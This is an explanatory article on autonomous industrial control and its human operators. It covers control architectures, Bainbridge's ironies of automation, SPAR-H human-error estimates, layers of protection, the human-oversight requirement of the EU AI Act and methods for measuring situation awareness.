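# Designing Autonomous Industrial Control Around Fallible Human Operators

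## How autonomous production is controlled and what the operator does

In autonomous production, computers make most of the moment-to-moment decisions in manufacturing or processing, such as how far to open a valve, which machine takes the next part, and what to do when a conveyor jams. An operator supervises the process from the shop floor or a control room and can intervene in it. Operators miss alarms, decide late and work from incomplete data, so a control system that relies on them has to allow for that. How a designer can do this depends on the structure of the system, and above all on which decisions it leaves to the operator.

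### From the control loop to supervisory control

The basic unit of automatic control is the control loop. Electronic Design's *The Industrial Control Model* gives the example of a tank of liquid that has to stay warm. Without automation, an operator watches the temperature and switches on a heating element when it drops too low. In a closed loop, a sensor measures the temperature and sends the value to a controller, which compares it with the set point, the temperature the liquid ought to have. If the set point is 60 °C and the reading is 57 °C, the control algorithm works out a response and sends a command to an actuator, here the switch on the heating element. The liquid warms, the sensor takes a new reading and the cycle repeats. A disturbance, such as an inflow of cold liquid, shows up in the next measurement, and the controller responds without anyone having to notice the change.

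Real plants run many loops at once and often nest them. NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), a US government reference on industrial control, describes loops whose set point depends on a variable from another loop and gives cycle times from milliseconds to minutes. An outer loop could measure the product leaving the next vessel and adjust the tank's 60 °C target accordingly.

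People cannot reliably keep up with the fastest of these cycles, so computers run the process, and a person sets goals, monitors and intervenes. This arrangement is called supervisory control. The *Condensed Handbook of Measurement and Control* contrasts the older operator, who judged a process by sight, feel, smell and sound and then turned a valve or added a shovelful of coal, with the modern one, who supervises the controller that makes the adjustments. Supervisory control took shape in 1960s research on lunar vehicles and manipulators that people would operate from Earth. Because of the signal delay, engineers gave the remote machine its own control loop and had the human send it short-range goals. The engineer Thomas Sheridan later divided the supervisor's work into planning, instructing the computer, monitoring it, intervening and learning from experience.

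In a plant, the operator does most of this through a human-machine interface, the screens and controls that display the state and history of the process and accept new set points. Pipelines, power grids and other dispersed systems report to a control centre, and NIST notes that this centralisation gives operators a view of the entire system. That view is always slightly out of date; in one layout in NIST's guide, the centre polls its remote devices at fixed intervals, such as every 5 or 60 seconds.

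### Strategic, tactical and operational decisions

A control loop can hold a temperature, but somebody has to decide what the plant should make. Manufacturing engineers usually classify these decisions by time horizon. *Reducing myopic behavior in FMS control* (Zambrano Rey, 2014) describes the standard scheme for flexible manufacturing systems (FMS), which are computer-controlled groups of machines and transport devices that can process several kinds of product at once.

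At the strategic level, a company chooses its products, machines and floor layout, and issues a master production schedule based on forecasts. At the tactical level, planners turn that schedule into production orders, procure materials and check roughly whether the plant has enough capacity. At the operational level, the plant carries out the orders under the day's conditions, which involves deciding what to process next, when to release it and on which machine, and monitoring for deviations. A planner may have weeks to discover a wrong forecast, but an operator has far less time to deal with a jammed conveyor while orders keep arriving.

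Decisions at the operational level are also hard to compute. Scheduling a flexible manufacturing system is a harder version of a problem that is already NP-hard, so no known method finds the best schedule quickly for large problems. By the time a computer has found one, a machine may have failed and made the schedule useless.

### From one controller to many decisional entities

The simplest arrangement gives every operational decision to one computer with data on the whole floor. Such a controller can in principle optimise everything together, but it has to work through the whole problem again after each disturbance, and plans now change more often because customers want more variants in smaller lots. Manufacturers met a related difficulty in the 1980s, when they tried to join automated workstations into fully computer-run factories. *Design of Holonic Manufacturing Systems* (Van Brussel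 and Valckenaers, 2017) attributes the failure of that programme to subsystems that nobody had designed to fit into a larger whole.

The alternative is to spread the decisions over many units. A decisional entity, or agent, is any autonomous unit that can communicate, decide and act within the control system, such as the software attached to a machine, a transport shuttle or a single product. A part that reaches a junction can then compare the queues at two machines and join the shorter one. However, *A MARL Centered Reference Architecture for Large Language Model Augmentation* (2026), a design for factories with learning agents, starts from the observation that no unit on the factory floor has built-in knowledge of how its own choice affects the whole system. Researchers call the resulting short-sightedness myopic behaviour.

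Control architectures differ in how much of the system each unit's data covers and in which units can overrule others. The table follows Zambrano Rey's classification.

| Architecture | Who sees what | Who can overrule whom |
|---|---|---|
| Centralised | One controller has data on the entire system | The controller commands everything |
| Hierarchical | The top unit tracks the whole system over the full planning period; lower units cover smaller parts and shorter periods | Each level commands the one below, which obeys and reports back |
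| Heterarchical | Each unit has local data and whatever the others send it | Nobody; units of equal rank cooperate or negotiate |
| Semi-heterarchical | Local units have local data; an upper unit has a wider view | The upper unit advises or sets limits; within them the local units decide |

When a drilling machine breaks down in a hierarchy, the fault report goes up to a level with the authority to reschedule, and new orders come back down, which takes time. In a heterarchy, the parts heading for the drill choose another machine at once, but ten of them may choose the same one. A semi-heterarchical system allows the same quick reaction and adds an upper unit that can send some of them elsewhere.

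That upper unit does not have to give direct orders. *Industry 4.0* (Derigent, Cardin and Trentesaux, 2020), a review of two decades of such architectures, describes a supervisor that removes a machine from the list available to product agents because maintenance is coming up. Other designs change their structure as they run. In Paulo Leitão and Francisco Restivo's ADACOR architecture, agents follow an optimised schedule from their supervisors until there is a delay or machine failure, then reorganise. Derigent and colleagues warn that systems of this type can switch too often or unnecessarily, and that researchers have hardly studied the drawbacks of switching.

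Central and hierarchical control optimises production well but responds weakly to change, while heterarchical control responds well but decides on partial knowledge (Leitão and Restivo, 2005). *KAPPS* (2026), which describes an architecture for factories that recover and reuse products, argues for decentralised control because agents that do not wait for a coordinator can handle a failure where it happens. Zambrano Rey reports that companies rarely adopted heterarchical control, because its outcomes are hard to predict and nobody could guarantee a minimum level of performance. This unpredictability also makes it harder for operators to judge when to step in, since they cannot tell what the agents will do together.

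An experiment with newer technology suggests that the ranking of control arrangements depends on the task. In *LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Control for Skill-Based Smart Manufacturing*, Köhle, Anicic and colleagues (2026) used agents running on a large language model to control a simulated factory with six modules around a hexagonal conveyor. They ran nine production tasks ten times each under three arrangements. A single agent controlling everything and a group of equal agents that passed work to one another each had an average success rate of 93%. An orchestrator that delegated to module agents did less well overall, but it was the only arrangement to succeed in all ten runs of a task in which the conveyor reported success even though a plate had not moved.

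The orchestrator's global view, which Köhle and colleagues credit for its result, cannot be the whole explanation, because the single agent received the same description of the factory and did not match that result. The equal agents were also better informed than agents in a classical heterarchy, since the software attached the current factory state to every message they received. The experiment therefore tests how to divide control more than how to divide information.

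### Holons and the PROSA architecture

Much of the research on combining hierarchy with local autonomy is called "holonic". Arthur Koestler, writing in 1967 about social and biological systems, coined the word "holon" for something that is both a whole and part of a larger whole. In manufacturing, a holon is a decision-making entity that usually has a physical part, such as a milling machine, and a digital part that represents and controls it. Several machine holons can make up a workcell, which is also a holon, and several workcells can make up a factory. A holonic control architecture is a control system of cooperating holons.

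The hierarchies in such a system are loose. As Van Brussel and Valckenaers describe them, a holon can belong to several at once, a hierarchy can be temporary, and a higher level advises a lower one without commanding it. Valckenaers and Van Brussel were among the designers of PROSA, the most cited holonic architecture, which dates from 1998. Its initials stand for its four kinds of holon:

- A product holon holds the knowledge of how to make one type of product, including the operations, process parameters and quality requirements.
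- A resource holon joins a machine, vehicle or other scarce resource to the software that controls it and keeps its schedule.
- An order holon manages one job, finding a route through the available resources and reserving time on them.
- A staff holon supplies the others with expert advice, such as a centrally computed schedule, and has no power to impose it.

To plan a job, the order holon gets the possible next operations from the product holon and requests simulated runs from the resource holons that could perform them. It then selects the best result and books it. Bookings expire unless the order holon keeps confirming them, so obsolete plans are removed automatically. If a staff holon has supplied a schedule, the order holon follows it until it becomes infeasible or a significantly better route is found.

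In this scheme, Van Brussel and Valckenaers list personnel among the resources, next to equipment, and human input among the things a staff holon may draw on. A person is therefore either a resource to schedule or a source of advice that an order holon may discard, and does not supervise in either role. Derigent and colleagues give people more standing, holding that every holon must contain an interface to humans. They report that designers often treat the operator as a human holon that cooperates with the artificial ones.

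### What remains for the operator

Under all of these architectures, people must still set the goals and decide, for example, whether avoiding a late order matters more than lowering the energy bill. Zhang (2026), in *Agent Manufacturing*, observes that even highly automated factories rely on people to interpret what a customer needs, reschedule after disturbances, settle conflicts between cost, quality and lead time, and use judgement in situations the written procedure doesn't cover. People must also monitor the process, which involves long stretches of watching equipment that is working normally.

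Designers cannot anticipate everything that will happen over the life of a plant, so the operator in effect finishes the design on site. Conventional agents are little help with unforeseen events because their designers fix the possible messages and negotiation rules in advance. Such an agent can accept or refuse a job but cannot propose a kind of solution that the rules lack. Agents that run on language models can propose new kinds of solutions, and those in the simulated factory diagnosed faults without pre-programmed diagnostic logic. Few have reached real production, though. Zhang cites a survey in which 75% of such industrial systems were at technology readiness levels 4 to 6, roughly from laboratory validation to a demonstrated prototype, and only 9.1% had deployment-oriented evidence.

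The operator must also be able to overrule the agents. In a hierarchy, the operator can do this with one command at the top level. A heterarchy has no top level, so the designer has to work out which agents receive the operator's order and how the others adjust to it.

Planning software commonly assumes that operators work at a constant rate. *Human-Centricity in Industry 5.0* (Pereira, Ferreira and Paulo, 2026) found that traditional production models treat workers as standard resources with fixed service rates, so a tired worker gets the same load as a fresh one.

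According to Derigent and colleagues, the operator must be aware of the situation to decide accurately, and the industrial system must assume that the operator is imperfect. They say classical design often relies instead on an operator who is always in charge and always decides well and in time. Trentesaux and Millot (2016) named this operator the "magic human" in *A Human-Centred Design to Break the Myth of the “Magic Human”*.

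They argue that holonic design makes it easier to bring a real person into the loop, for three reasons. First, each holon handles only its own data, so designers already treat missing data as normal, and an ill-structured decision (one for which the goals, options or relevant data are not fully known in advance) is not exceptional. Second, the autonomy of the holons and the openness of the architecture leave room for original solutions that a person invents in an unexpected situation. Third, designers can easily pair the operator with a companion holon, an assistant agent that helps the operator understand what is happening.

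Derigent and colleagues base these design claims on the structure of holonic systems, without trials on operators. Even when software tolerates missing data, the operator may still decide poorly without it. Leaving room for operators to invent a solution helps only if they notice the problem early enough to do so. The companion may be easy to attach but leave the operator no better informed, and experiments would be needed to find out.

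## The assumption of a perfect operator and how safety engineers count human error

The assumption of a "magic human" comes from designing the machinery first and thinking about the operator afterwards, which Trentesaux and Millot call techno-centred design. Engineers deliberately ignore the operator while the system runs correctly, then expect the operator to handle situations that the automation cannot. By then the operator often lacks the information needed to make a sound decision.

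A project at UPHF, a university in northern France, split the assumption into perfect observations, decisions and actions. When a conveyor jams, a magic human sees the jam at once and knows which parts are stuck on it, finds the best new route within seconds, accounts for every late order, and enters the route without error. A real operator can go wrong at any of these points. The operator may notice the jam immediately but send the parts to a machine that is due for maintenance, or pick the right machine but type the wrong number.

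Designers outside manufacturing make the same assumption. Chanel, Roy and colleagues, who work on the supervision of robots and drones, observe in *Mixed-Initiative Human-Automated Agents Teaming* (2020) that designers usually treat the human as an ideal agent who takes over whenever the automated one fails. But a poor interface, complicated automation, time pressure or emotional commitment can weaken a person's ability to take over.

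Trentesaux and Millot want designers to define the operator's role at the start. They would divide the system into levels, for instance strategic, tactical and operational decisions, and assign the work according to what people can and cannot do. The amount of automation would depend on the situation. They base their argument on examples from manufacturing, energy and transport, and examples can show that the problem exists but not how common it is.

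### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

Three decades earlier, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that the more advanced a control system is, the more may depend on its operator. She was mainly concerned with process plants where a computer normally has control and a person takes over when conditions become abnormal.

The argument begins with a designer who considers operators unreliable and tries to eliminate them. But designers also make errors, which can be a major source of operating problems. The designer can also remove only the tasks that somebody knows how to automate. The operator is left with an arbitrary set of tasks and may get little support from the design in doing them. These tasks are mostly monitoring the automation and taking over when it fails.

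Taking over requires manual skill, which fades without practice. An experienced operator raising the temperature of a tank by hand makes a few well-timed adjustments and lets the liquid settle. A novice overshoots and overcorrects, so the temperature swings around its target. After a long period of monitoring, the experienced operator may perform like the novice and may not be able to tell whether a swing comes from a fault or from their own clumsy correction. Takeovers also tend to happen when something is already wrong, so the operator needs more skill and a lighter workload than usual.

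The operator also has to understand the process well enough to invent a response. People recall knowledge easily only if they use it often, and Bainbridge held that this kind of knowledge develops only through acting on the process and seeing the result. She reported a concern that the automated plants of her time relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations of operators would not have.

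Besides general knowledge, operators need to know what the plant is doing at the moment. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to respond quickly to a failure has no time to prepare this way, and so decides on minimal information.

Bainbridge thought monitoring was partly impossible, although it looks like the easier job. Vigilance studies going back to 1950 had found that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An automatic alarm therefore has to do the watching, and someone has to notice if the alarm stops working. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, since people can write numbers down without taking them in. Operators also cannot verify the computer's decisions as it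 makes them, because the company installed it to decide faster than a person and take more variables into account. They can only judge whether the decisions seem acceptable, using the human judgement that the company considered inadequate for the task.

Her remedies depend on how fast a failure develops and on what it costs to stop:

- Where shutting down is simple and cheap, the system should do it automatically.
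- Where a failure takes only seconds, the response has to be automatic and reliable. If that is impossible and the cost of failure is unacceptable, nobody should build the process.
- Where there is a little more time, operators can gain some with responses they have practised heavily on a realistic simulator.
- Where the process can wait several minutes, an operator can work out what is happening and shut it down by hand.

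Bainbridge also wanted automation to fail obviously. A controller that keeps compensating for a slow leak holds the readings steady, which hides the leak until the controller can no longer compensate. More alarms are only a partial answer, because too many at once (an alarm flood) will confuse the operator. To preserve skills, she suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift or, failing that, giving them simulator practice. Nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so training has to teach general strategies. The most successful automated systems rarely need intervention, so they may need the most spending on operator training.

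Bainbridge's paper is a five-page synthesis, and some steps in its argument are better supported than others. Experiments support its claims about the limits of vigilance and the difference between practised and unpractised operators. Her prediction about later generations was a reasonable extrapolation, but she had no data to test it.

*The ironies of human factors* (2025) applies Bainbridge's idea to the profession that studies operators. Human-factors engineers tend to treat variability in human performance as a liability, and they use training, procedures, design and automation to control it. According to the paper, few of these measures would work if people did not vary what they do to suit the circumstances. Bainbridge had similarly noticed that plants train operators to follow procedures and then, because procedures cannot cover every event, rely on the same operators to supply the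 missing intelligence. A fair account of operators therefore has to include the failures they prevent as well as those they cause.

### Human reliability analysis and SPAR-H

To calculate how likely an accident is, safety engineers in the nuclear industry have long had to estimate the probability that an operator will fail, as well as the failure rates of pumps and valves. The methods for estimating the operator's probability of failure are called human reliability analysis.

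One widely used method is the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's SPAR-H (Standardized Plant Analysis Risk-Human Reliability Analysis). *SPAR-H Step-by-Step Guidance* (Whaley, Kelly and colleagues, 2011) explains how to apply it. The analyst starts with a human failure event, such as an operator failing to restore cooling in time, and normally divides it into diagnosis and action. Diagnosis covers all the thinking, from interpreting the instruments to deciding what to do, and action covers carrying out the decision. Under ordinary conditions, the nominal error probability is 0.01 for diagnosis and 0.001 for action. The action figure reflects error rates for simple acts such as pressing a button or turning a dial.

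The analyst then adjusts these figures for eight performance-shaping factors, the conditions that make an error more or less likely.

| Factor | Example of a condition that makes error more likely |
|---|---|
| Available time | The task takes all the time there is |
| Stress | Unexpected alarms, continuous loud noise or a threat to the plant |
| Complexity | Several faults at once, with ambiguous symptoms |
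| Experience and training | Less than six months of relevant experience or training |
| Procedures | Instructions with missing or ambiguous steps |
| Ergonomics and interface | Instruments that the operator cannot see from the controls |
| Fitness for duty | Fatigue, illness or distraction |
| Work processes | A shift handover that omits ongoing maintenance |

Each rating has a multiplier. A value of 1 leaves the nominal probability unchanged, a higher value raises it and a lower one reduces it. If N is the nominal probability and P is the product of all the multipliers, the simplest estimate of the human error probability (HEP) is N × P. This can produce impossible results: with N = 0.01 and P = 200, the "probability" would be 2. SPAR-H therefore has a correction:

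HEP = N × P / (N × (P − 1) + 1)

Suppose an operator has to diagnose a cooling fault under high stress (multiplier 2), using a poor interface (10), and the fault is moderately complex (2). The product P is 40, and the calculation is:

HEP = 0.01 × 40 / (0.01 × 39 + 1) = 0.4 / 1.39 ≈ 0.29

The correction amounts to multiplying the odds of an error by P. A probability of 0.01 means odds of 1 to 99. Multiplying these odds by 40 gives 40 to 99, or 40 errors in 139 attempts. The resulting probability can approach 1 but never exceed it.

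The method's 2005 manual calls for the correction when three or more factors are negative, as they are here, but Whaley and colleagues present it as a remedy for cases where the plain product might exceed 1. Under a strict reading of their guidance, the product of 0.40 would stand, so an analyst should record which rule produced the figure.

A designer can also use the calculation to decide what to fix. If a better interface brought its multiplier down from 10 to 1, P would fall to 4 and the error probability to about 0.04. Errors in pressing the right button add only about 0.001 under ordinary conditions. In this example, nearly all the risk comes from misdiagnosing what has happened, and most of the avoidable risk comes from the interface.

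Whaley and colleagues warn against counting one influence twice. If the operator is stressed only because the display is poor, the analyst should leave out the stress multiplier, and P would be 20. They also expect that, once an accident has begun, most actions will have error probabilities between 0.1 and 0.0001, so the worked case describes unusually bad conditions.

At the other extreme, they suggest never estimating the probability of a single human error below 1 in 100,000. They reason that heart attacks kill men in their forties at a rate of about one in a million per hour, and a lower estimate makes little sense when the chance of the operator dying on the job is of the same order. Extra time does not guarantee success. During the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, operators had many hours and still made mistakes.

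### Layers of protection and credit for an alarm

Chemical plants and refineries often use a simpler calculation called layer-of-protection analysis. The analyst takes one accident scenario, estimates the frequency of the event that could start it, and multiplies this by the probability that each layer of protection fails. An operator who responds to an alarm can be one of these layers.

Analysts typically assume a 0.1 probability that an operator will fail to take the correct action on demand in a well-designed system, according to HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* similarly treats a basic safety alarm and the operator's response as together reducing risk by a factor of up to 10. IEC 61511, the international standard for safety systems in the process industries, sets a comparable limit. According to a 2016 presentation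 by the Health and Safety Laboratory, part of HSE, analysts can credit a plant's ordinary control system, including the operator's actions, with reducing risk by a factor of less than 10 as a protective layer.

Consider a vessel whose pressure control fails about once in ten years, a frequency of 0.1 a year. This is close to the limit in IEC 61511, which is 0.00001 dangerous failures per hour, or about 0.09 over a year of continuous running. When the pressure rises, an alarm sounds and the operator should close a valve. If the operator fails to do so, a separate automatic trip shuts the process down, and the trip fails once in a hundred demands:

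0.1 upsets a year × 0.1 operator × 0.01 automatic trip = 0.0001 accidents a year

That is 1 in 10,000 a year. The result depends directly on the figure for the operator:

| Assumed probability that the operator fails | Calculated accident frequency |
|---|---|
| 0.29, as in the SPAR-H example | About 1 in 3,500 a year |
| 0.1, the usual assumption | 1 in 10,000 a year |
| 0.001, close to a magic human | 1 in 1,000,000 a year |

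Assuming an operator error probability of 0.001 makes the plant look 100 times safer than the usual assumption does, although nothing on the site has changed. If the company tolerates no more than 1 such accident in 100,000 years, the vessel needs more protection under the usual assumption. With 0.001, the same vessel passes easily, and the company may never install that protection. An engineer could arrive at 0.001 by mistake, by taking the SPAR-H rate for pressing a button and forgetting that the operator must first decide which button to press. Whaley and colleagues say that analysts should not routinely leave out diagnosis, for much the same reason.

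The equipment alone can fail too often for a figure as low as 0.001 to hold. *Using Alarms As An Independent Layer of Protection* calculates that the hardware of an alarm layer (the sensor, the logic, the display and the device that carries out the response) has a failure probability of 0.045 with ordinary control equipment and 0.024 with safety-rated equipment. Even with a flawless operator, an alarm layer on ordinary equipment would fail 45 times as often as the 0.001 assumption implies. With an operator who fails one time in ten, the whole layer would fail about 14% of the time. To achieve the full tenfold reduction with that equipment, the operator would have to fail less than about 6% of the time.

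The layers must also be independent for the multiplication to be valid. If a broken pressure sensor caused the upset and also drives the alarm, the alarm may never sound, so the operator's response should get no credit. Similarly, an operator who caused the upset by misunderstanding the process may still misunderstand it when the alarm sounds.

### How far to trust the numbers

These calculations look more precise than the evidence behind them. SPAR-H came into wide use even though its main documents didn't clearly explain where the multipliers came from. Boring and Blackman (2007) set out to explain this in *The Origins of the SPAR-H Method's Performance Shaping Factor Multipliers*. Most of the values come from THERP, a 1983 handbook for nuclear plants, so applying them to a modern factory with cooperating software agents is a large extrapolation.

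A plant can estimate operator error from its own records where they exist. The Health and Safety Laboratory lists a site's historical performance ahead of predictions from human reliability methods, and unsupported published figures last. But records of rare events accumulate slowly. If the upset in the pressure example occurs once in ten years and the operator fails one time in ten, the plant can expect one recorded failure per century. Within the working life of the equipment, its records could not show whether the operator's probability of failure was 0.1 or 0.001. Simulator trials can supply more cases, though a crew in a simulator expects something to go wrong.

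Dependence between errors is a more serious difficulty, because it can make the combined probability wrong even when each separate figure is right. Two errors with a probability of 0.01 each will both occur 1 time in 10,000 if they are independent, but 1 time in 100 if the first makes the second certain. Whaley and colleagues trace this dependence to mindset, since an operator who has misread the situation will probably take several wrong actions as a result. Adding a second person does not always solve the problem, because a checker who knows and trusts the operator, stands beside them and uses no form is likely to repeat the error.

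SPAR-H accounts for dependence between human errors with five levels, from zero to complete. Whaley and colleagues advise analysts to look for a psychological reason, such as misleading feedback or a fault that resembles a familiar one, before assuming that two failure events are linked. New information can break the link by forcing the operator to reconsider. The advice is sensible, but it leaves the choice of level largely to the analyst. In 2011, further guidance on how to choose the level was still in development.

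Analysts also rely on expert judgement at other points. Under SPAR-H, the time available for diagnosis is "extra" when it is up to twice the nominal time needed and also exceeds 30 minutes. Extra time cuts the error probability by a factor of ten, so two analysts who estimate 29 and 31 minutes could reach very different results. Whaley and colleagues acknowledge that no one can sharply separate the levels, and they advise treating 25 to 30 minutes as nominal. They also require analysts to adjust only the factors that clearly drive performance in that case. But a factor about which the analyst has too little information then receives the same value as an ordinary one, so a plant that nobody has examined closely may look better than it is.

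SPAR-H is also limited because it starts with a failure event that somebody has already identified. It can estimate how likely an operator is to miss a known alarm, but it is little help in predicting whether the operator will invent a good response to a situation nobody foresaw. Derigent and colleagues' case for holonic design relies partly on operators inventing such responses.

Leaving the number out is still no safer, because a design that relies on the operator without a figure for operator failure in effect sets that figure to zero. A rough estimate of 0.1 is better because the designer then has to ask what happens when the operator fails. It also credits the operator with stopping nine upsets out of ten.

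### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

European law will also require some designers to plan for the person who supervises. Article 14 of the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, obliges the provider of a high-risk AI system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be in a position to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and detect anomalies in its operation
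- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- stop the system in a safe state

The measures must be proportionate to the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of use.

Whether Article 14 covers an industrial controller depends on what the controller does. A conventional control loop that follows rules written entirely by people, such as one in a simple tank heater, generally falls outside the Act's definition of AI. The Act's Annex III lists AI systems that serve as safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, so one that protects a power grid from overload could be high-risk. An agent that only chooses which machine a part goes to next is not on the list. The annex does include AI that allocates tasks to workers based on their individual behaviour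 or personal traits, which could cover software that assigns jobs to operators based on their past performance.

AI can also be high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that certain EU product laws require an outside body to assess. For a safety function inside a factory machine, the manufacturer has to check both the law on that type of machine and the 2026 amendments to the Act.

As of December 2026, Article 14 does not yet apply to high-risk systems. An amending regulation moved the date for Annex III systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 but left their oversight duties unchanged (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*). The date for high-risk AI in regulated products is August 2028. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026) calls the amendments more cosmetic than real and thinks they mainly bought time.

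A legal duty of oversight can bring back the assumption of a perfect operator if people treat the operator's presence as proof of safety. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, argue that the phrase "human in the loop" often provides this empty assurance. They accept the phrase for supervisory control as Sheridan described it, which contains a real loop. For systems in which people and machines make decisions together, they call for closer study of what the person can see, when they can intervene, and whether intervening has any real effect. Article 14 sets no maximum for how often the overseer may fail. A provider could supply a clear display and a working stop button without knowing how many operators would press the button in time, and a safety analyst would still have to estimate that number.

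## Situation awareness: what it is, how it is measured and how operators lose it

Human-factors researchers use the term "situation awareness" to mean perceiving what is happening in a process, understanding what it means and anticipating what comes next. Operators need it to realise that something is wrong in time to press a stop button. The term came from military aviation, and *Situation Awareness* (Wickens, 2008) traces its spread into training, error analysis and design. It has critics, partly because it is easier to say after an accident that an operator lacked awareness than to measure awareness beforehand.

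### Perception, comprehension and projection

The engineer Mica Endsley proposed the usual definition of situation awareness in 1988. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) sets out its three levels. Level 1 is perceiving the elements of the environment "within a volume of time and space", level 2 is comprehending their meaning, and level 3 is projecting their status in the near future.

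For example, a controller might hold a heat-producing reactor at 80 °C by adjusting a cooling-water valve. As scale slowly blocks the valve, the controller opens it wider, from 40% at 6 am to 70% at noon, and the temperature stays at 80 °C. Perception means noticing the change in valve position. Comprehension means working out that the valve is probably restricted, because it has to open wider to provide the same cooling. Projection means seeing that, at five percentage points an hour, the valve will be fully open by 6 pm, after which the temperature will rise because the controller cannot open the valve any further.

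Any of the three can fail:

- **Perception:** The operator watches the temperature trend and never opens the screen with the valve positions. The temperature is perfect, so there is no obvious reason to look.
- **Comprehension:** The operator sees the 70% but puts it down to a warm day, which would also call for more cooling.
- **Projection:** The operator knows about the scale, assumes the valve will last as long as the previous one did, and books the cleaning for the next morning.

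These failures need different remedies. Displaying the valve position next to the temperature would help the first operator, who never saw the position and so would not benefit from a course on valve fouling. The second operator needs to see the expected valve position for the current conditions, and the third needs an estimate of the time remaining.

Endsley (1995), in *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems*, treats attention and working memory as critical limits on situation awareness. An operator can look at only a few of several hundred readings at a time, and has to remember a valve's position at 6 am to notice that its position at noon is odd. Experience helps, because someone who has met a fouled valve before recognises the pattern without reasoning it out. Endsley's model also separates awareness from the decision and action that follow it, so an operator can understand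 a fault completely and still choose the wrong response.

Operators also find it harder to maintain awareness during the long periods of monitoring that Bainbridge warned about. *Managing the unexpected* (2025), a study of alarm responses in control rooms, points to the same risk, known as the out-of-the-loop problem. People have difficulty detecting trouble and taking over after automation has been doing the work.

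### Measuring awareness with SAGAT, SPAM and SART

Military programmes often require a new system to maintain or improve its users' situation awareness, but Mantua (2023) notes in *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing* that testers have no single standard way to measure it. Three established methods are based on different ideas of what awareness is.

Endsley developed the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). The researcher first works out what an operator needs to know to do the job and turns this into questions at all three levels of situation awareness, such as how far open the cooling valve is, why it has moved, and which limit the process will reach first. The operator then runs a simulated plant. At an unpredictable moment the simulation freezes, the screens go blank, and the operator answers some of the questions from memory. The simulation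 then resumes, and the researcher scores the answers against what the simulator recorded when it froze.

Endsley's *Measurement of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* reports two studies that found SAGAT's interruptions did not change the behaviour under study. However, SAGAT needs a simulator, because nobody can freeze a working refinery. An operator who knows exactly where to find valve positions may also score poorly for not memorising them. And the researcher has to write the questions in advance, which is difficult for events that nobody has foreseen.

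The Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM) measures awareness while the displays stay on and the work continues. Operators first see a prompt, which they accept when they are ready for a question. The delay before they accept measures workload, and the time they then take to answer correctly measures awareness. SPAM is based on the idea that knowing where to look is part of awareness, so an operator who finds a valve's position in two seconds counts as having a better grasp of the plant than one who takes fifteen. But busy operators may answer late or not at all, so data can be missing for the moments of greatest interest. A question about the valve may also lead the operator to look at it, creating the awareness it was meant to measure.

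SART, the Situation Awareness Rating Technique, asks people to rate themselves. After the task, the operator gives ten ratings from 1 to 7 in three groups: the demands of the situation (D), the attention the operator could supply (S), and the operator's understanding (U). The score combines the totals:

SART = U − (D − S)

SART is quick and cheap, and it works on a real plant, but people cannot rate their knowledge of something they have missed. Suppose one operator overlooked the blocking valve and had a quiet shift, with D = 6, S = 20 and U = 15. The score is 15 − (6 − 20) = 29. A colleague on an identical shift found the fault and spent the afternoon working on it, with D = 15, S = 22 and U = 16. That score is 16 − (15 − 22) = 23, lower than that of the operator who missed the fault. SART is better suited to finding out how confident and how stretched people feel.

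Salmon and colleagues reviewed existing measures of situation awareness for use in military command and control, where many people in different places each see only part of the situation. They concluded that there was not yet a valid and reliable measure for such settings. A large plant with several control desks and a crew outdoors is similar in many ways.

### How well the scores predict performance

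A measure of awareness is useful to a designer if people who score well on it also run the process well. Endsley (2021) reviewed 243 studies in *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness* and found that SAGAT and SPAM predicted performance about equally. SAGAT was more sensitive (94% against 64% for SPAM), meaning it more often detected a difference between the displays, training or automation being compared. Endsley developed SAGAT, so independent checks of these findings matter.

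In one such check, *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification*, Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020) strongly criticized the same synthesis, which had appeared online in 2019. They objected that it gave a paper the top score for predictiveness if even one result was statistically significant, and that it averaged only the significant correlations. Excluding the others removed about half of the reported effects and, by their calculation, inflated the average by 56%.

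Such a filter inflates the result. In a study with 20 participants, a correlation has to reach about 0.44 to be significant at the usual 5% level. If the true correlation is 0.2, most studies of that size will miss the threshold, and every positive result that passes will be more than twice the true value. Averaging the results that pass does not remove this inflation.

A newer synthesis, *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), pooled 265 effect sizes from 87 studies and found a moderate positive association between awareness and task performance. A moderate correlation is conventionally about 0.3, which accounts for about 9% of the variation in performance. An association of that size makes awareness worth measuring, but it is too weak for a designer to treat a better SAGAT score as evidence of fewer accidents.

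The blocking valve example suggests one reason the link is not stronger. Until 6 pm the controller holds the reactor at 80 °C whether or not anyone has noticed the fault, so an operator who is unaware of it still gets perfect results that afternoon. Awareness affects the outcome only once the automation can no longer compensate, and many experiments contain few such moments. The relationship may also be nonlinear. Mansikka, Virtanen and colleagues (2021), in *Team situation awareness accuracy measurement technique for simulated air combat*, found a curved relationship between a team's awareness and its performance, so the same gain in awareness corresponded to different changes in performance depending on how aware the team already was.

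### How one fault becomes an alarm flood

Alarms are supposed to direct operators' attention to faults so that they do not have to find every one by scanning the screens. HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?* says every alarm should be relevant, have a defined response, and come early enough for the operator to carry it out. But alarms can also destroy situation awareness. The *Human-system Interface Style Guide for ACORN Control System* (2026), written for a particle accelerator, warns that alarm floods, false alarms and unclear messages can leave operators worse off than the problem the alarms were meant to solve would have.

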